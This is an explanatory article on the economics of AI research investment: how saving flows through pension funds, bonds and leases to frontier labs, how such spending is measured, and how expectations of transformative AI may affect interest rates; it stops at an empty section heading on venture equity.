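# What determines investment in AI research and development

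## How saving becomes AI research, and how the spending is measured

AI research investment is spending meant to produce better AI systems. It covers researchers' pay, experiments, training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and the computing for experiments and training. A handful of frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. Private investors and companies supply most of these labs' money, and nearly all of it starts out as saving, which is income that a household, firm, government or foreigner did not spend on consumption.

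Until recently the sums were small. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) put purchases of shares in AI start-ups at about $5 billion worldwide in 2016. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted $344.66 billion of private investment in AI companies in 2025. The two totals come from different databases, so their ratio is only a rough guide to growth. Neither measures research spending; the 2016 figure, for instance, includes start-ups that applied existing techniques to health care or advertising.

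### Research and the computing that serves users

Computing used to improve AI is hard to distinguish from computing used to serve customers, because the same chips can train a model and then run it to answer users' requests, called inference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, schedules training around the hours of peak demand to reduce its costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A data center run this way might answer customers' questions in the afternoon and train the next model at night.

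A data center's construction cost is a poor measure of research investment, which depends on how the operator uses the computing. If a data center costs $1 billion a year to own and run, and training and experiments take up 40% of its computing, then $400 million of that is AI research investment and the other $600 million is a cost of serving users. The operator can change the split from one week to the next without spending more.

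Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, used press reports to try to separate Anthropic's research spending from its other expenses in 2025. Of about $9.7 billion in total, about $4.1 billion went to computing for research and $2.7 billion to inference. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else, and some of those staff worked in sales or accounting. So even for Anthropic, one of the better documented labs, the estimate of research investment that year ranges from $4.1 billion to $7.0 billion.

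### The saving–investment identity

National accounts tie saving to investment by arithmetic. Leaving aside income earned abroad, a country's output *Y* equals consumption *C*, plus the government's current purchases *G*, plus investment *I*, plus exports *X* minus imports *M*:

*Y = C + G + I + X − M*

National saving *S* is what remains of income after consumption and current government purchases, so *S = Y − C − G*. Substituting gives *I = S + (M − X)*. A country that imports more than it exports has to cover the gap by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets, which makes *M − X* the net inflow of foreign saving. Splitting national saving among those who do it gives the usual form:

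*domestic investment = household saving + corporate saving + government saving + net inflows from abroad*

Corporate saving is profit that firms keep instead of paying out. Government saving is negative when current spending exceeds revenue.

"Investment" in this equation means new buildings, equipment, software and research. It does not include buying shares, which often only changes their owner. Anthropic's planned stock market listing includes both new and existing shares. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the company proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Existing holders would sell another 24 million shares, and Anthropic would receive nothing from those. The money from the new shares would become investment only when the company spent it on something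 that lasts.

The identity between saving and investment holds every year, whatever caused the year's events, so it cannot show which changed first. Saving may change first, when households decide to save more, which lowers interest rates and encourages companies to build. In other cases investment changes first. When a cloud company borrows from a bank to build a data center, the bank creates a new deposit, the builders earn more than they otherwise would have, and they save part of the extra income. In a third case, an American company imports $1 billion of chips. Investment and imports each rise by $1 billion, and the inflow from abroad balances the equation without any American saving more.

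The identity also does not determine what share of investment goes to AI. Companies can build more data centers without total investment rising, if builders put up fewer houses. Whether an extra dollar of saving leads to any extra AI research depends on how interest rates, lenders and companies respond, and only evidence about their behavior can show how they do.

### From a pension contribution to a training run

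Suppose a firefighter in Arizona pays a dollar into a pension. The state's Public Safety Personnel Retirement System holds around 17% of its assets in private credit, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Private credit is cracking, but pension funds aren't blinking*. Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or the public bond market, so about 17 cents of the average dollar in the system is in such loans. Savers can rarely trace a given cent, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) pieced together the financing behind Anthropic's data centers, which is one plausible route for the money.

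One of the sites is Lake Mariner. Project companies sponsored by its developer, TeraWulf, sold $3.2 billion of bonds to institutional investors at 7.75% interest. Suppose the firefighter's fund bought some of them. Saving becomes investment, in the sense of the identity, when the project companies pay the money to builders and equipment suppliers. As TeraWulf delivers each building, the cloud company Fluidstack begins paying rent on it under a ten-year lease, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack to use the space.

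Anthropic gets the chips separately, through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own and borrow against one project. The vehicle has obtained commitments of $34.5 billion in debt. It uses the money to buy racks of Google's AI chips as they become available and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Once a hall has both power and chips, Anthropic can start a training run in it.

From then on, money also flows in the other direction. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays the project company, the project company pays its bondholders, and the pension system collects interest. Google has agreed to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The bondholders earn the same 7.75% whatever the chips compute, even if Anthropic uses the whole site to serve customers.

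Other retirement money is invested through ordinary bond managers. Financial Radars' *Your 401(k) May Not Be as Conservative as You Think* (2026) describes a $16 billion data center project in Michigan that is intended for OpenAI and has Oracle, the software and cloud company, as its main tenant. PIMCO, one of the largest bond managers, was in talks to provide $14 billion of that as debt.

Much saving never passes through a fund. The hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud and data center companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, according to Chicago Booth (2026), and had roughly $380 billion of capital expenditure. Their operations still brought in more cash than they spent on building. When Alphabet puts its profits into a data center or Google DeepMind, its managers both save the money and choose where to invest it.

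The flow can widen or narrow at four stages:

1. how much households, firms, governments and foreigners save;
2. where intermediaries send the savings;
3. what firms and governments choose to fund;
4. what the money buys.

A simple product keeps the stages apart. Let *S* be the saving available, *a* the share of it that reaches AI companies and their infrastructure, *r* the share of that which they devote to research, and *p* the price of a unit of research input, such as an hour of a chip's time. The quantity of research input is then

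*Q = S × a × r ÷ p*

If saving falls by 5% while *a* rises by a tenth, from 2.0% to 2.2%, *Q* still grows by 4.5%, provided *r* and *p* stay the same. Shifts in *a* of that size are common. The Arizona system plans to raise private credit from 17% to 20% of its assets, which would expand its lending by nearly a fifth even if firefighters saved no more. According to Stanford HAI, private investment in AI companies rose by 127.5% in 2025, while total saving did not rise nearly as much.

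The four terms also affect one another. A rush of money into AI raises *p* when chip makers cannot expand quickly, and part of the new funding goes to suppliers as higher prices. A lab that expects chips to be scarce may sign leases years ahead, which changes what lenders have to finance today.

### What the usual measures count

No statistical office publishes a series for AI research investment as defined here. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical standards, notes that AI investment does not yet have a standard definition as an asset category. Such investment overlaps with computing equipment, with software and databases, and with research and development (R&D). Writers instead use four kinds of figures, each collected for another purpose.

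**Venture and private investment** is the most quoted measure. It records what investors pay for stakes in companies that do not trade on a stock exchange. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* lists what one such series, compiled by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, leaves out: debt, grants, listed companies, corporate R&D, government funding and data centers. The series therefore excludes Google DeepMind, which is part of a listed company. Many deals have no published price, so the compilers use the median of similar deals. Stanford HAI found only $12.4 billion of private investment in China in 2025, but warns that this figure leaves out government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

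These series also count money that doesn't pay for research. Stanford HAI's broadest total for 2025, $581.69 billion, includes $214.44 billion of mergers and acquisitions, in which most of the cash goes to the acquired company's former owners. A lab may also hold the money it raises for years, so a record year for fundraising can come long before the research it funds. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its public offering and still had $131 billion on hand.

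**Capital expenditure**, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Listed companies report it every quarter, so the figures are timely and fairly reliable. Capex leaves out salaries and includes all the capacity that hyperscalers build for inference and their cloud customers. Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to the frontier labs.

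Leasing makes capex understate what a company spends on computing. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has pointed out that a hyperscaler that rents a data center replaces a large upfront payment with several years of operating expenses, and most of the debt stays with the landlord. Two companies with identical computing can therefore report very different capex.

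Announced commitments are an even looser measure of spending, because they include money that has not yet been spent. Anthropic's compute commitments came to $895.4 billion, according to a filing covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments would last more than 22 years, so they make sense only if spending keeps rising steeply.

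**Reported research spending** comes closest to the definition. The US survey of business R&D, run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), includes researchers' salaries and overheads clearly tied to research. It excludes market research, and it also excludes routine testing and quality control unless they are integral to a research project. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* reports that American businesses performed $37.0 billion of AI R&D in 2022, about 5% of the $691.5 billion they spent on all R&D.

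The official series is out of date. Anthropic alone reported $9.74 billion of R&D in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. That is more than a quarter of what all American businesses spent on AI R&D in the whole of 2022. Company accounts are more recent, but a diversified firm usually reports one R&D figure for all its products and doesn't list AI separately.

**Government research budgets** cover grants, public laboratories and contracts. By Stanford HAI's count, the United States spent about $20.4 billion on AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, and European governments spent about $3.7 billion on contracts. These totals include some spending that is not research, because contracts often buy finished systems for an agency's own use. They also leave out tax relief and the pay of university staff whose salaries come from general funds.

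The OECD and the European Commission estimate AI investment from the national accounts. Their method, set out in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (2025), multiplies each type of spending by an "AI intensity" derived from patents, university programs and workforce data. The estimates are comparable across countries but very broad. They include corporate training and telecommunications equipment, so they are a better measure of how far an economy is adopting AI than of how much is spent on improving it.

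### Why the measures do not add up

Each of these figures measures the same money at a different stage, so adding them together counts it more than once. Suppose investors buy $100 million of new shares in a lab. The lab spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on renting computing for experiments. To serve that contract, a cloud company has bought $50 million of chips with money it raised by selling bonds. Private investment is recorded as $100 million, the lab's R&D as $100 million and the cloud company's capex as $50 million. The total is $250 million, for $100 million of research. Including the bonds would raise it to $300 million.

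The same problem can arise within one company's accounts. For the first half of 2026, alongside its $9.74 billion of R&D, Anthropic reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Costs are classed as R&D by their purpose and as compute by what the company bought. A training run fits both categories, so adding the two figures could count its cost twice.

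Statisticians faced the problem of double counting long before AI. When one American university passes $2 million of a grant to another, both report it as research spending. In fiscal 2023, universities reported spending $5.3 billion that they had received this way. NCSES corrects its national totals for the overlap. Its surveys also distinguish who pays for research from who performs it. Of the $37.0 billion of AI R&D that businesses performed in 2022, they paid for $33.4 billion themselves, and outsiders paid for the other $3.6 billion. Any part of that $3.6 billion that came from a government would be counted twice in a total that added public budgets to company R&D.

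Measuring AI research investment only at the laboratory avoids double counting. The total is the researchers' pay plus the cost of the computing they use for training and experiments, regardless of who owns the chips or who lent the money to buy them.

Even a correct dollar total would not measure the amount of research. To compare years, an economist would want a price index for what the money buys, but Our World in Data notes that none exists for AI. It uses the US consumer price index instead, which measures what else the same money could have bought. Some AI inputs have become much cheaper over time, so adjusted spending can stay flat while the computing it pays for grows. When chips or researchers are scarce, adjusted spending overstates the growth in research, because part of the increase is only a rise in the price *p*.

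## Household and foreign saving, and the interest rate

AI companies draw on the same saving as homebuyers, manufacturers and governments, and all of them pay interest to use it. Long-term decisions depend on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. A bond that pays 5% has a real rate of about 2.6% if investors expect inflation of 2.4%.

### What sets the supply of saving

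Most people save more when their income is unusually high and draw on their savings when it is low. Saving also varies with age, because workers in their fifties put money aside for retirement and retirees spend it. Saving in an aging country can rise for decades while a large generation approaches retirement, and then fall. In a column for the *Deccan Herald*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects saving to lag behind the demand for it. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, could raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more, while aging societies spend down their wealth.

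Expectations about future income can raise or lower saving. A programmer who expects a large raise next year has less reason to save now, while one who fears losing the job to AI has more. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* suggests that households at risk of losing work may save more and buy safe assets, which would lower interest rates.

Gains on AI shares could reduce saving. National accounts leave capital gains out of income, so when a shareholder sells some appreciated stock to buy a car, spending rises, income does not, and measured saving falls. If households spend an extra 3 cents a year for every dollar their shares gain, a $1 trillion rise in the value of their AI shares would lower saving by $30 billion a year.

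The effect could also be the opposite. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains go mostly to households that save a larger fraction as they get richer. Total saving then rises and interest rates fall, which helps sustain high share prices and investment in AI. Several studies have found that wealthy households consume a smaller share of what they have. This is not conclusive, because a household can save much of its salary and still spend part of a windfall. A direct test would compare the spending of households that held AI shares with that of similar households that held other assets.

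Foreigners supply much of the saving that Americans use. Countries such as China, Germany and Japan earn more than they spend and lend the difference abroad. In 2024 American households saved roughly 5% of their after-tax income, or about $1 trillion, and the net inflow from abroad was similar. If households saved one percentage point more of their after-tax income, that would add a little over $200 billion a year, more than half of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025.

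The real interest rate balances planned saving and planned investment. When companies want to invest more than savers will fund, they offer higher rates. Some households then save more, foreigners send more money, and some companies drop their projects, until saving and investment match. But households may not respond much. A couple who want $500,000 by retirement can reach it by saving less each month when the rate rises, which offsets the incentive to save more. If saving barely responds, most of the adjustment must come from companies canceling projects.

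### The Euler equation

Economists use the Euler equation to describe how a household chooses between spending now and later. Suppose a household consumes *C₀* this year and *C₁* next year. Its marginal utility, *u′(C)*, is the extra satisfaction it gets from one more dollar of consumption. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, so an extra $100 matters less to a rich household than to a poor one.

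A household that saves a dollar gives up *u′(C₀)* today. Next year it has *1 + r* dollars, where *r* is the real interest rate, and each of them is worth *u′(C₁)*. Because the household is impatient, it divides next year's satisfaction by *1 + ρ*. It has no reason to save more or less when the loss equals the gain:

*u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × u′(C₁) ÷ (1 + ρ)*

A common assumption is that marginal utility equals *C^(−1/σ)*. The number *σ* measures how willing the household is to shift consumption over time. If consumption grows at rate *g*, the condition becomes

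*1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^(1/σ)*

which is approximately

*r = ρ + g ÷ σ*

With impatience of 1% a year and *σ* equal to 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. The table keeps impatience at 1% and varies *σ* and growth.

| Growth in consumption | Real rate, σ = 0.5 | Real rate, σ = 1 | Real rate, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

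A single household that expects to be richer can borrow to spend more now without affecting the interest rate. When everyone tries to do this, the interest rate has to rise until they stop, because the world as a whole cannot consume next decade's output today.

### Why transformative AI might raise rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applied this reasoning to transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its benchmark is growth of 30% a year, which implies a real interest rate of 31% when *σ* is 1. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer much higher rates to attract funds.

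Expecting a catastrophe would also raise interest rates. If people think AI may kill everyone next year, they have less reason to save, and the yearly chance of extinction adds to *ρ*. A 10% chance would raise a real rate of 2% to about 12.5%. Economists therefore could not tell from a very high rate whether investors expected great wealth or extinction.

*AGI and the EMH* noted that the US 30-year real interest rate ended 2022 at only 1.6%, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In a March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considered that far too low for a market that expected 30% growth, but thought that 5% growth would be hard to detect in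 interest rates.

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. There are fewer independent observations than there appear to be in the charts, because ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years. They also used professional forecasts from 89 countries, and again found higher real rates where forecasters expected faster growth. None of these countries came near 30% growth, so the argument extrapolates far beyond the data.

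The link applies over long periods, but over a year or two a central bank can hold real rates above or below the level that balances saving and investment. US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, have argued that AI will raise productivity and lower inflation, and so justifies lower rates now. Krugman disputes this in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*. If Chow and colleagues are right that expected growth raises the balancing rate, cutting rates would move them further from it.

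### Saving to own a share of AI labor

In the Euler equation, people who expect AI to make them rich save less. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modeled a reason to save more. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, transformative AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives, and the wages they used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns that day:

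*household's AI labor = (k ÷ K)^λ ÷ average of (k ÷ K)^λ across households*

Here *k* is the household's capital and *K* is the average household's. If *λ* is 0, every household receives the same amount of AI labor. If *λ* is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor, and higher values give the richest a larger advantage.

Capital bought before transformative AI arrives earns its ordinary return and also brings a larger claim on future wages. Bonds bring no such claim, so they have to pay more. Suppose capital returns 3% a year, there is a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives within the year, and the extra claim from owning a dollar of capital would then be worth $1.50. The claim has an expected value of 7.5 cents per dollar of capital, so a bond must pay about 10.5% to compete.

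Maresca used published forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and assumed that productivity growth would then jump from 1.8% to 30%. With *λ* at 1, one-year interest rates rose to 10–16%, compared with about 3% when *λ* was 0. Households saved more to get ahead of one another, but because they all did so, none gained an advantage. The extra capital lowered the return on capital even while interest rates stayed high. If investors behaved this way, AI companies would pay high interest on loans but could raise money cheaply by selling shares, provided that the shares carried a claim on future AI labor.

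A critic objected that this saving would not be self-defeating, because it would also pay for data centers. More data centers would bring transformative AI, and the higher consumption it allows, sooner. This effect is absent from Maresca's model, which has fixed arrival dates and a constant amount of AI labor. Maresca agreed that the model omits the link, which would be hard to include realistically, but maintained that the race for position is also real. Maresca cited the example of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who expected companies to race to add computing and to overbuild.

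The objection weakens the conclusion that households end up worse off more than it weakens the prediction about interest rates. Even if saving brought AI sooner, capital would still carry a claim that bonds lacked, and an earlier arrival would make that claim more valuable. The prediction has a different weakness. It requires savers to expect transformative AI and to believe that their wealth when it arrives will determine their share. Maresca acknowledges that the average household probably doesn't expect this, and real rates of 2–3% are consistent with the absence of such expectations.

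### Bond yields around model releases

If investors think AI will change the economy, news about AI's progress should move long-term interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on ordinary US government bonds and on inflation-linked ones, known as TIPS. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields fall when investors bid prices up.

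Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks afterward. To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on each side, and after a correction for the number of bonds tested, movements this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence. A different test, which shifted the record of yields forward and backward against the release dates, gave 8% and 15% for the same two windows.

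Some releases disappoint, so the two economists also sorted the dates using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier. Faster progress thus went with lower rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' reasoning implies if investors expect progress to bring growth.

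One reason for caution is that yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Outside experts had early access to some of the models, but other news could also have moved the market in those weeks. The pattern also lost statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of dates were removed, though it survived the removal of any single date. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered 2023 and 2024 and found that yields moved no more than usual around releases, though they moved down more consistently.

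In a simple version of the Euler equation, the average release would mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, which would cancel most of the growth investors normally expect. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

AI could benefit shareholders at the expense of people who buy safe bonds. Maresca later modeled this case. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Maresca's two models thus predict opposite movements in interest rates, depending on who gains from AI and which assets they hold.

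Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), offer an explanation based on government finances. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending, so good news about AI makes US debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors fully accounted for it, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change around the releases in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if this were the main cause.

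The effect may also depend on the type of model. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose after the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample consists almost entirely of closed models, so the combined effect of all AI releases on interest rates may be smaller than they estimated.

The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors respond to news about AI. It cannot show when they expect transformative AI, or even whether they expect it to raise growth, because a falling yield means different things under the competing explanations.

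### Why markets might not reveal AI timelines

Investors could take transformative AI seriously without much effect on long-term rates. Suppose there is a chance *p* that, by the time a bond matures in *T* years, its owner will be dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. The bond is then worth *1 − p* times what it would otherwise be, and its yearly yield rises by *−ln(1 − p) ÷ T*. A 20% chance adds 2.2 percentage points to the yield on a ten-year bond but only 0.7 points to the yield on a 30-year bond.

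This makes the ten-year rate the better test of short timelines. In September 2026 the US government sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.653%, the highest since 2008, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That yield could reflect up to about a 6% chance of such an outcome within ten years if the yield would have been 2% without AI, or up to about 15% if it would have been 1%. Nobody can observe the yield without AI, and it depends partly on pension funds and insurers, which buy long bonds to match the payments they owe.

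Uncertainty about growth complicates the inference further, since people save more when they might end up poor. Chow and colleagues' own formula subtracts a term for it:

*r = ρ + g ÷ σ − variance of growth ÷ (2σ²)*

If *σ* is 0.5 and people are certain that growth will be 2%, the real interest rate is 5%. If they instead expect 5% growth on average, but with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate falls to 3%. AI could therefore raise expected growth and still lower interest rates if it also put many people's incomes at risk.

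Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another difficulty: economic growth "is not really one thing." If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as drugs that extend life, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to the rich, and they will keep saving. A comment on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* agrees that this weakens the inference but argues that it doesn't defeat it, because most investors who expected AI to make them richer would probably still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them.

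Chow and colleagues respond to doubts about markets by arguing that mispriced bonds would offer a profit on the order of $1 trillion in US government debt alone. But an investor who bets on higher rates profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the money, and a bet on extinction pays nothing if extinction comes first. Wachter and Wachter infer high expected growth from companies' AI capital spending, which also points to higher expectations than bond yields do. Low real rates are still evidence that bond investors as a group do not expect 30% growth within a decade, but they are much weaker evidence about later dates or a smaller acceleration.

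### Whether AI borrowing crowds out other investment

AI can also raise interest rates because companies borrow to build data centers. Halperin cited a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thought such borrowing was probably already raising rates.

How much extra AI investment raises the real interest rate and reduces other investment depends on how savers and other borrowers respond. Suppose AI companies want to invest an extra *D*, and each one-point rise in the real rate increases saving, including money from abroad, by *s* and reduces other investment by *i*. The rate then rises by *D ÷ (s + i)* points, and other investment falls by *D × i ÷ (s + i)*.

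If AI companies want an extra $300 billion a year, with *s* at $100 billion and *i* at $200 billion, the interest rate rises by one percentage point and other investment falls by $200 billion. If foreign savers respond strongly enough to raise *s* to $400 billion, the rate rises by half a point and other investment falls by $100 billion. The calculation assumes that the economy is already at full capacity. If many builders are out of work, the construction generates part of the saving that pays for it, and AI displaces less of other investment.

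Many investors believe that crowding out has begun. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. The same month, National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) reported that investors and analysts widely agreed that AI borrowing was straining the market's ability to absorb debt. A Kiplinger column, *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy*, made a similar case in October and added that this would create problems for a heavily indebted US government.

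The timing fits, but other forces also pushed rates up. Tariffs in 2025, the conflict between the United States and Iran in March 2026 and large budget deficits all came before the September auction, and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate the day before it. In November, AI shares fell sharply and investors worried that data center construction would slow. Real rates should then have fallen if AI borrowing had been the main reason they were high. But an index of inflation-linked bonds around the world lost 1.91% that month, while ordinary government bonds lost 0.43%, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), which suggests that real yields rose. The report attributes the change partly to central banks' greater willingness to raise rates, so a single month cannot rule out an effect from AI. AI borrowing has probably added to real rates, but these reports do not show how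 much.

Higher interest rates deter some borrowers more than others. One extra percentage point adds about $4,000 to the first year's interest on a $400,000 mortgage, enough to put off some buyers. A frontier lab that expects its revenue to double within a year will rarely cancel a training run over the same increase. So when AI borrowing pushes rates up, much of the saving it absorbs would likely otherwise have financed housing and other projects with modest returns. AI's share of investment can therefore grow even if households don't save more.

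## How financial markets carry savings to AI developers

A frontier lab may be willing to pay a higher interest rate than a homebuyer and still find it harder to borrow. A bank can sell the house if the homebuyer stops paying, but a lender to a failed research project may have nothing to sell. Independent labs therefore raise much of their money by selling shares, while lenders finance a growing share of data centers.

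### Why outsiders hesitate to fund research

An inventor might put her own savings into a project if she expected a return of 10%, while an outside investor would fund the same project only for an expected return of 20%. *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) reviews the evidence on this gap. When the gap is large, some worthwhile projects go ahead only if the inventor is already rich or the company is already profitable.

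Part of the gap comes from uncertainty. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of producing something worth $2 billion, but otherwise produces nothing. On average, it returns twice its cost. A shareholder who pays for the project in exchange for half of it breaks even on average. A lender receives only the loan plus interest, and only if the project succeeds, so the lender would have to charge 900% interest to break even on average. Nobody knows the odds of a real project this precisely. In some data on innovation, a few enormous successes bring in so much of the profit that the usual ways of pricing risk don't work.

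Outsiders also know less than the inventor about how good a project is. Suppose half of projects are good and worth $200 million, half are bad and worth $50 million, and each needs $100 million. Investors who cannot tell them apart value each at $125 million and demand an 80% stake. The owner of a good project would then give up $160 million of value for $100 million of cash. Some owners refuse, which leaves a worse mix, and if enough of them leave, investors stop funding anyone. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the slang for bad used cars. Inventors could reduce it by revealing more, but their competitors would learn the details too.

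Managers may not do what investors want. Some spend on nicer offices or on growth for its own sake, and others avoid risky research because they could lose their jobs if it fails. Heavy debt limits waste, since the company has to use its cash to pay interest, but it also leaves less money for research. Hall and Lerner note that the debt-funded buyouts of the 1980s almost all took place in industries where research hardly mattered.

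Even a lender with good information would have little to seize if the borrower defaulted, because wages make up half or more of ordinary R&D spending, and much of the knowledge they pay for is lost when employees leave.

Hall and Lerner also give a formula for how much research has to earn. Leaving out taxes and price changes, each dollar of research must bring in at least

*r + δ + m*

a year, where *r* is the return that investors require, *δ* is the rate at which the results become obsolete and *m* is the cost of changing the size of the research program. If results lose 40% of their value each year and investors require 10%, research has to earn 50% plus *m*. A rise in *r* to 15% raises that bar by a tenth at most. For a building that loses 3% of its value a year, the same rise lifts the bar from 13% to 18%, or by more than a third. A lab whose models are out of date within a year or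 two should thus worry more about whether it can get money at all than about the exact price.

Hall and Lerner concluded that small and new innovative firms face a high cost of capital. Venture capital, in which funds buy stakes in young private companies, only partly relieves this problem. They found mixed evidence for large firms, although these firms prefer to fund research with their own cash. The effect of finance on R&D is hard to measure because companies keep R&D steady when money is tight to avoid losing trained researchers. American firms drew heavily on their cash reserves to do this between 1998 and 2002.

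Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, tested whether the supply of finance contributed to the American R&D boom of the 1990s. They estimated how closely R&D at high-tech firms followed cash flow and the money raised from selling shares. Both had significant effects at young firms, but neither did at mature ones. The effects at young firms were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom.

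Good research prospects can raise both a firm's share price and its R&D, so the two could move together even if finance had no influence on R&D. Comparing young firms with mature ones partly addresses this problem, because mature firms could see the same technological opportunities. But young firms may have been better placed to use them.

Loans seem to matter less for research than shares do. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that better developed credit markets had a modest effect on investment in buildings and equipment and none on R&D. Kerr and Nanda partly disagree in *Financing Innovation*, citing a growing body of work that finds debt does play a role in innovation.

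If the pattern of the 1990s holds, research at OpenAI or Anthropic depends more on the mood of investors than it does at Google DeepMind, whose parent company can pay for research from profits. But the two independent labs are far larger than the young firms of the 1990s, and a much larger share of their research uses equipment that lenders will finance.

### Why lenders will finance a data center

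Epoch AI's figures imply that computing made up at least 59% of Anthropic's research spending in 2025. Lenders can value, insure and take over computers and the buildings that house them. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calculated the cost of a 200-megawatt campus, which draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes.

| Part of the campus | How the cost arises | Cost |
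|---|---|---|
| Building | 200 megawatts at $11 million each | $2.2 billion |
| Power supply | Substations and grid connections | $0.4 billion |
| Chips and other equipment | 140 megawatts at $40 million each | $5.6 billion |
| Total | | $8.2 billion |

Lenders often finance 70–80% of the cost of the building and power supply, or $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion in this case. The owners would have to cover the remaining $6.1 billion to $6.4 billion, mostly for equipment, with their own funds or loans secured by the chips.

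An empty data center is poor collateral, so lenders focus on the tenant's creditworthiness. The hyperscalers have investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies give to companies they consider unlikely to default. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating and could not have supported loans on this scale alone. By renting from hyperscalers, they in effect relied on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness.

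Renting also lets a lab use more computing at first with its own money. If the campus rents for $2 billion a year, a lab with $10 billion could buy one campus or rent five for a year. Renting would give it five times the computing for experiments that year, but the lab would have spent its money by the end of it and might still owe rent on longer leases. Anthropic has signed about $530 billion of data center leases, according to *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026).

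### Venture and strategic equity

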